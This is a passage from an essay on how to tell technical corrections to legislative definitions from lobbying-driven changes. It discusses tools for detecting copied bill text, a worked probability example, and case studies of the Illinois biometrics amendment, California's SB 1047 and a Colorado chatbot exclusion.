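A technical correction repairs a mistake, so someone should be able to name a product that the old text wrongly covered or missed. The council can name the electric wheelchair, but a lobbyist who only calls a definition unworkable has not met this test. Any product named also needs to be checked against the text. Andreessen Horowitz listed three models in its complaint about SB 1047's fine-tuning limit, and the limit applied to none of them. The test misleads when people disagree about what the law is for, because they then also disagree about which products it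 wrongly covers or misses. Facebook and the users who sued it could agree on how the photo-tagging tool worked and still disagree about whether the Illinois law should cover it.

The new text should change how the bill treats that product and nothing else. To check this, a drafter can list products near the boundary and apply both versions to each. The council's exclusion fails this test because it removes scooters and cars from the definition along with wheelchairs. But a change can also reach too far by accident. SB 1047's drafters repeated a $10 million clause in the wrong place, which exempted cheaply altered copies of models, apparently unintentionally.

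The source of the wording is another clue. If the council's exclusion appears word for word in a letter from the scooter company, the company probably supplied it. Researchers can now search thousands of bills for such matches, but a match is weaker evidence than it seems.

It also helps to ask whether the people a change removes from the law's scope are the ones who wanted it. This test isn't conclusive, because every narrowing frees someone, and even a correct repair has beneficiaries, such as wheelchair users. Software companies gained when the EU's Council cut statistical methods from the definition of AI, though the Council had a sound reason. Pressure can also broaden a definition. For example, YouTube's competitors wanted Australia's law to cover YouTube.

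Timing matters because opponents have little chance to find a change filed in the last days of a session, in a bill about something else. But drafters also make honest corrections under deadline, and honest mistakes like those in California's 2018 privacy law. Timing also can't reveal pressure applied before the bill was introduced. If a company wrote part of the introduced text, there is no amendment whose date could be checked.

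A final test is whether experts with no stake in the bill accept the change. Such experts are hard to find because many specialists work for industry or campaign groups. A drafter can reduce this problem by asking a factual question, such as whether a face scanner passes a beam over the face, instead of asking whether the bill is good. But some disputes are about interpretation rather than fact. Arkansas's expert witness and its lawyer disagreed about whether the state's law covered Snapchat because they read "primary purpose" differently.

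### How programs find copied wording

LobbyPlag compared members' amendments to one EU law with lobbyists' papers. Burgess and colleagues attempted the same for all fifty US states in *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016). According to DSSG's project page, *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, the tool drew on more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation, which are ready-made texts that lobbyists write for legislators to file.

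Comparing every pair of documents word by word could have taken thousands of years, so the program first picks the 100 documents that most resemble a bill overall, then looks for the best-matching passages in each. To score a passage, it adds two points for every word that matches and subtracts one for every mismatch or gap. "Any machine with wheels and an electric motor" and "any device with wheels and an electric motor" share seven words and differ in one, so they score 13. Scoring passages instead of whole documents lets the program find one copied page in a 900-page bill.

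DSSG got a decent set of matches by keeping only scores above 100. A higher cut-off produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. A cut-off of 100 works much better for finding copied bills than copied definitions, because a passage needs at least 50 matching words to reach it. The definition of "scan" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) is 23 words long, so an identical definition in a company's published draft would have scored only 46.

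USA Today and The Arizona Republic published a larger count in 2019. According to the Center for Public Integrity, which took part in the project, reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills, most of them from 2010 to October 2018. The program compared two documents only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", and then looked for a shared string of at least six words. It scored each pair out of 100 by the length of the longest shared string and the number of shorter ones.

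About 10,000 bills, roughly 1 percent of the total, scored 80 or more. The journalists estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too, but left them out to be cautious. A bill with a single copied definition would probably score too low to count.

For AI bills, the most useful study is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It compares 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells software for managing employees. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces conservative model bills.

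A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences, each at least ten words long, matched it by 80 percent or more. Twelve bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled ALEC's. That is at most 1.4 percent of the sample. The number of bills resembling Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, possibly in part because of bad publicity.

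The results depend on the cut-off. An earlier investigation by the news site The Record had linked six state bills to Workday's text. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of them, but a Connecticut bill fell short of their cut-off and an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed met it. They looked only at the latest version of each bill, so their count cannot be used to tell whether a clause was there from the start or was added by amendment. The ACLU was not neutral, since it had endorsed a federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's text, but it published its matching rule, so others can repeat the count.

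Removing one word from a definition can double a law's scope. Rodilla points out in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse* that older methods, which match text, cannot follow an amendment that only deletes an article or a number, because the amendment need not repeat the words it removes. He is using language models to trace about 93,000 amendments from the Spanish parliament, and has more than 5,000 hand-coded amendments to check the results against.

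A lobbyist can also avoid detection by rewording a clause, because *The Legislative Influence Detector* treats a synonym as a mismatch. Newer tools compare meaning as well. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of states' advice to schools, counted exact phrases of five, eight and ten words that documents shared, then used a language model to count sentences that were close in meaning. Its examples of copying include passages that West Virginia and Utah shared with a template from the organisation TeachAI.

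Searching by meaning finds reworded copies, but it also finds documents that are only about the same subject. CongressRA, a research assistant described in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025), searches summaries of congressional bills this way, and a query about immigration reform returned 100 of them. A person would still have to read those bills to learn whether any two shared an author.

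### Why a match is weak evidence

Two texts can match because one copied the other, because both copied a third, or because there are few sensible ways to express the same idea. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns journalists that seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states and that most bills on opioids contain a standard definition. This ambiguity is especially common with technology, which has a small shared vocabulary. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of the AI they use, makes the same point about why the lists resemble one another.

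States also copy from each other. LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, traced bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy and found extensive borrowing from interest groups and other states. Borrowing between states was greatest when they had similar politics and similarly professional legislatures. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used shared text only to measure how similar two bills' policies are, which does not require knowing who wrote the bills.

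Some simple arithmetic shows how much a match is worth. Take 200 changed definitions, of which 100 came from pressure and 100 were technical corrections. Suppose legislators copied an outside group's words in 60 percent of the pressured changes and 20 percent of the corrections. These are illustrative rates, not measurements. A search then finds 60 matches among the pressured changes and 20 among the corrections:

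60 / (60 + 20) = 75 percent

A match raises the probability of pressure from 50 to 75 percent, so one in four matched changes is still a correction. Pressure also led to 40 of the 120 changes without a match (33 percent), so the lack of a match does not rule it out.

The answer also depends on how many of the changes came from pressure. If only 50 of the 200 did, the search finds 30 matches among them and 30 among the 150 corrections, so a matching change is equally likely to be either kind. If half of the changes came from pressure but legislators copied 40 percent of corrections rather than 20, a matching change has a 60 percent chance of having come from pressure.

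Several clues together can be much stronger evidence than one alone. Suppose late amendments are twice as common among pressured changes as among corrections. If the starting odds are even, a match raises the odds of pressure to three to one, and a late date doubles them to six to one, or about 86 percent. But this calculation works only if the clues are independent, and they probably aren't. A legislator in a hurry is more likely both to file late and to copy whatever text is available, so a late date probably less than doubles the odds.

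Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, article by article, with what large technology companies had asked for. Shared positions are weaker evidence of influence than shared wording, because people are far more likely to reach the same position independently.

### When the lobbyist is right

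A company's request to change a definition can be both self-interested and correct. A company that makes fingerprint readers, for example, knows better than a senator whether a definition of "fingerprint" fits its devices.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a theory that supports this. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which doesn't fit the description, often given by earlier political scientists, of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds. One estimate cited in the paper put the extra contributions that won a legislator's vote at $180 for the 1985 farm bill and $130 for the 1990 one, which seems far too little to buy a vote. Many groups with no money to give also get plenty of access.

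Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts with legislators' lack of time. A legislator cares about many issues, has a small staff and must work hard on a bill to influence it. Lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who share their aims. Hall and Deardorff call this help a subsidy because it lets those legislators do more towards their goals without changing the goals themselves. State lawmakers defended model bills to the Center for Public Integrity in much the same way, saying that corporations and interest groups have time to study what a proposed bill would do.

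If this theory is right, honest help and pressure would both be expected to result in copied wording and a grateful company. Checking where the wording came from and who benefits therefore cannot distinguish the two.

Even when lobbyists' corrections are accurate, they affect which mistakes legislators hear about. A company has good reason to report that a definition wrongly covers its product, but little reason to report that one wrongly leaves it out. If legislators correct only the mistakes that lobbyists report, definitions will narrow over time, even if each correction is justified. Campaign groups report some of the gaps, but they usually have fewer staff to find them.

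When an amendment combines a technical correction with a change made under pressure, the best way to separate them is to compare the adopted text with the narrowest fix that would have solved the problem. For the park rule, the narrowest fix that lets wheelchairs in is to add "except wheelchairs". The council's text also removed scooters and electric cars from the definition. The wheelchair complaint cannot explain those removals, so they need another justification.

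The evidence is strongest when someone proposed a narrower fix at the time. In California in 2019, Senator Jackson proposed sparing companies impractical searches for personal data without changing the definition of de-identified data, and the bill's author refused. A drafter can create such evidence by proposing narrower wording and recording the reply.

If a change goes further than correcting the mistake required, something else influenced it, but that might be caution, haste or principle rather than pressure. The narrowest fix can be a bad one, because a law with forty precise exclusions is hard to follow and needs a new amendment for every new product. Legislators may also choose broad words openly, as a matter of policy.

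### Three changes put to the tests

The table applies the tests to three changes. The Colorado exclusion was in the bill from the start, so for that column the "old text" is the bill's main definition without the exclusion.

| Test | Illinois definition of "scan", 2016 | Deleting "in 2024" from SB 1047's compute test | Colorado exclusion for built-in features, as introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
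| Can anyone name a product the old text treated wrongly? | Disputed: photo-tagging tools | Yes: a larger model trained in 2026 | Yes: a help button in tax software |
| Does the new text change only that? | No: it also frees live cameras | Yes | No: it also frees artificial friends in social networks |
| Where did the words come from? | They resemble defendants' arguments in court | Nothing to trace, because it is a deletion | Other states' bills had similar exclusions |
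| Who leaves the law's scope? | Most companies that scan faces or eyes | Nobody; models enter | Companies that put chatbots in larger products |
| When and where did the change appear? | Five days before adjournment, in a bill on unclaimed property | Early, in its own bill | In its own bill, from the first day |
| Do experts with no stake accept it? | A judge later rejected the same idea | Committee staff recorded the mistake | None on record |

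*Proposed Amendment to Illinois Biometrics Privacy Law Introduced Then Stalled* (2016), a post on the law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, defended the Illinois amendment, saying that adding "physical or digital" before "photographs" hardly changed the law's intent. That is fair for those three words, but the definition of "scan" and the wider exclusion of derived information had larger effects.

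In a letter to Senator Link, the digital rights group EFF (2016) explained that nearly all face, iris and retina systems start by taking a digital photograph, so excluding everything derived from photographs would exclude nearly all of their data. The group also knew of no scanner that used an "electronic beam", because scanners that sweep a beam over a person use light. It concluded that the law would in effect protect only fingerprints and voiceprints.

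The World Privacy Forum (2016) made a similar argument to another senator. It said biometrics professionals considered it relatively unambiguous that scanning almost always begins with an image. But it also claimed that the existing definition included photographs, although the Act excludes them by name. Both groups campaign for privacy, so they were not neutral. Their account of how scanners work is still good evidence because any engineer could check it, but the claim about photographs shows why a reader should check their other claims.

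The amendment also echoed how defendants in pending lawsuits interpreted the Act, according to National Law Review. Google argued in its own case that only in-person scans counted. Judge Edmond Chang rejected this argument in 2017, Courthouse News reported. He reasoned that advances in technology had prompted the Act, so legislators were unlikely to have limited how companies could take the measurements. Chang was not an expert in biometrics, but he had no stake in the result.

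Even if the Act covered the tagging tools by mistake, Link could have fixed that more narrowly by excluding templates made from pictures that users upload. His text would also have exempted a shop that used cameras to recognise customers at the door, an example from EFF's letter, and the public record contains no complaint that the Act wrongly covered shops. The amendment therefore looks like a change made for an interest group in response to a real ambiguity, though no document shows who wrote it.

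The deletion from SB 1047 is much easier to judge, because it closed an obvious gap and brought models into the bill's scope. The timing is also unremarkable. The 5 June print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists amendments on six dates since 20 March, and the phrase was gone from the compute test by the third, months before the final vote. Committee staff are not AI engineers, but they could see this mistake by reading carefully.

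The June changes to the same definition were more mixed. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* connects both the removal of the performance test and the new $100 million condition to critics' fears that the bill would cover many more models, including small ones that matched a large model's general ability. The critics' example of a small but capable model was plausible, but the $100 million condition exempted other models too. Mowshowitz attacked that condition while praising some of the other June changes as good clarifications. An amendment often contains several changes, so a drafter needs to test each one separately.

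The timing test doesn't work for the Colorado bill, because the feature exclusion was already there when the bill was introduced. Representative Camacho told The Colorado Sun that the bill incorporated parts of laws in California, Maine and New York. California's law has no such exclusion, but several 2026 bills in other states did. The newspaper also found that nobody had yet registered to lobby against the bill, perhaps because companies were content with it or just because it was new.

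It is more informative that legislators later wrote a narrower version. The limits that a Senate committee added in May were meant to exempt help chatbots without exempting companion chatbots, so the introduced exclusion was broader than it had to be. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that Georgia's SB 540 goes further in the other direction and covers chatbots inside other platforms with no exemption. Colorado's introduced exclusion was thus partly a technical correction and partly, most likely, a change for companies that put chatbots into larger products. The only evidence that it was made for those companies is who benefited and how similar the bills were.

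### Drafting so that others can check

Drafters can make these judgements easier for themselves and later readers. The simplest way is to keep a list of test products, with the result legislators want for each, and apply every new version of the definition to all of them. Programmers similarly rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to their software. The list should include products near the boundary and some that don't exist yet, such as an AI model that matches today's best using half the computing power.

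Such a list would have caught several of the mistakes in earlier bills. In Arkansas, applying the 2025 dashboard rule to two children, one with an account and one without, would have shown that parents could monitor the wrong one. In California, listing a copy of a model altered for $50,000 would have exposed the misplaced $10 million clause. Companies will lobby over which products go on the list, but that argument is easier to follow than one over adjectives. The list probably belongs in a committee report, because a judge might treat a list in the law itself as complete.

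Software can help catch another kind of mistake, circular definitions. Pham and colleagues draw a bill's definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to every defined term it relies on, and search for loops. They found a loop of three definitions in the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. Some loops are harmless, but others hide a loophole. Colorado's feature exclusion refers back to the term it helps to define, so a search like this could have flagged it before the vote.

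Each change also needs a written reason that names the product that prompted it, the person or group that asked for it and any narrower wording that legislators rejected. A few legislatures come close to this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained why it added a revenue threshold to SB 53, so readers could check that reason against the higher figure in the enacted law. For the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, the Council of the EU (2026) published one document of drafting suggestions and comments from 21 governments, with each request listed by country. Ireland, for instance, asked for a separate definition of "financial institution". Official reasons can be incomplete or self-serving, but critics can try to disprove a specific reason once it is in writing.

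Legislators can make a product's exclusion depend on the trait that worries them. For example, a law can exclude a chatbot inside another program only as long as nobody has designed it as a companion. Companies then have little to gain by hiding a risky product inside an exempt one. A company must be able to show that it meets the condition, and an official must be able to check, so requiring that a language model "cannot produce" something is a poor choice. If the condition repeats the main definition, the exclusion does nothing.

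Finally, numbers and lists need a review date. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million condition beside it. A review should cover all the numbers in a definition together. A scheduled review also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for, and fewer people will be watching if an agency makes the change than when a legislature votes. So the agency should have to publish test products and written reasons, as the legislators did.
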